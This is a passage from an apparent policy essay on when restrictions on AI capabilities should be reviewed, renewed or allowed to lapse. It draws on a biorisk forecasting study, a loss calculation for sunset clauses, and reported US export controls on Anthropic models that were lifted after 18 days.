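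Anderljung and Hazell think that restricting capabilities is warranted only when, among other things, other interventions are insufficient, so a restriction should also come up for review when those interventions improve. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts considered a future in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, close to their 0.3% baseline, if AI companies also made their safeguards resistant to jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A screening law would therefore be a good reason to reconsider a blanket restriction on biology, though the estimate doesn't separate the law's effect from that of the AI safeguards.

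The arrival of substitutes is another condition for reviewing a restriction. Open-weight models are about three months behind the frontier, so a yearly review could leave a restriction in place for most of a year after it stopped preventing harm.

The developer or regulator must also decide whether the restriction lapses or continues if nobody completes the review. A sunset clause makes it lapse. In the example, wrongly lifting a blanket restriction causes a loss of 2.0 per request and wrongly keeping it causes a loss of 0.7, so a sunset clause is better only if the chance that harm is still at the high end has fallen below about 26%. For severe misuse, a restriction should usually continue by default, with a duty to publish the reasons for renewing it.

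The US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after 18 days, largely because the government had a specific worry that Anthropic could address. But *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the Commerce Department imposed them in a private letter, so outsiders had no published conditions for ending them. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, said this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to the government choosing customers.

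Part of the arrangement has continued after the controls ended. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic agreed to inform the government of malicious activity and to work with it on protocols and releases for the two suspended models and future ones.
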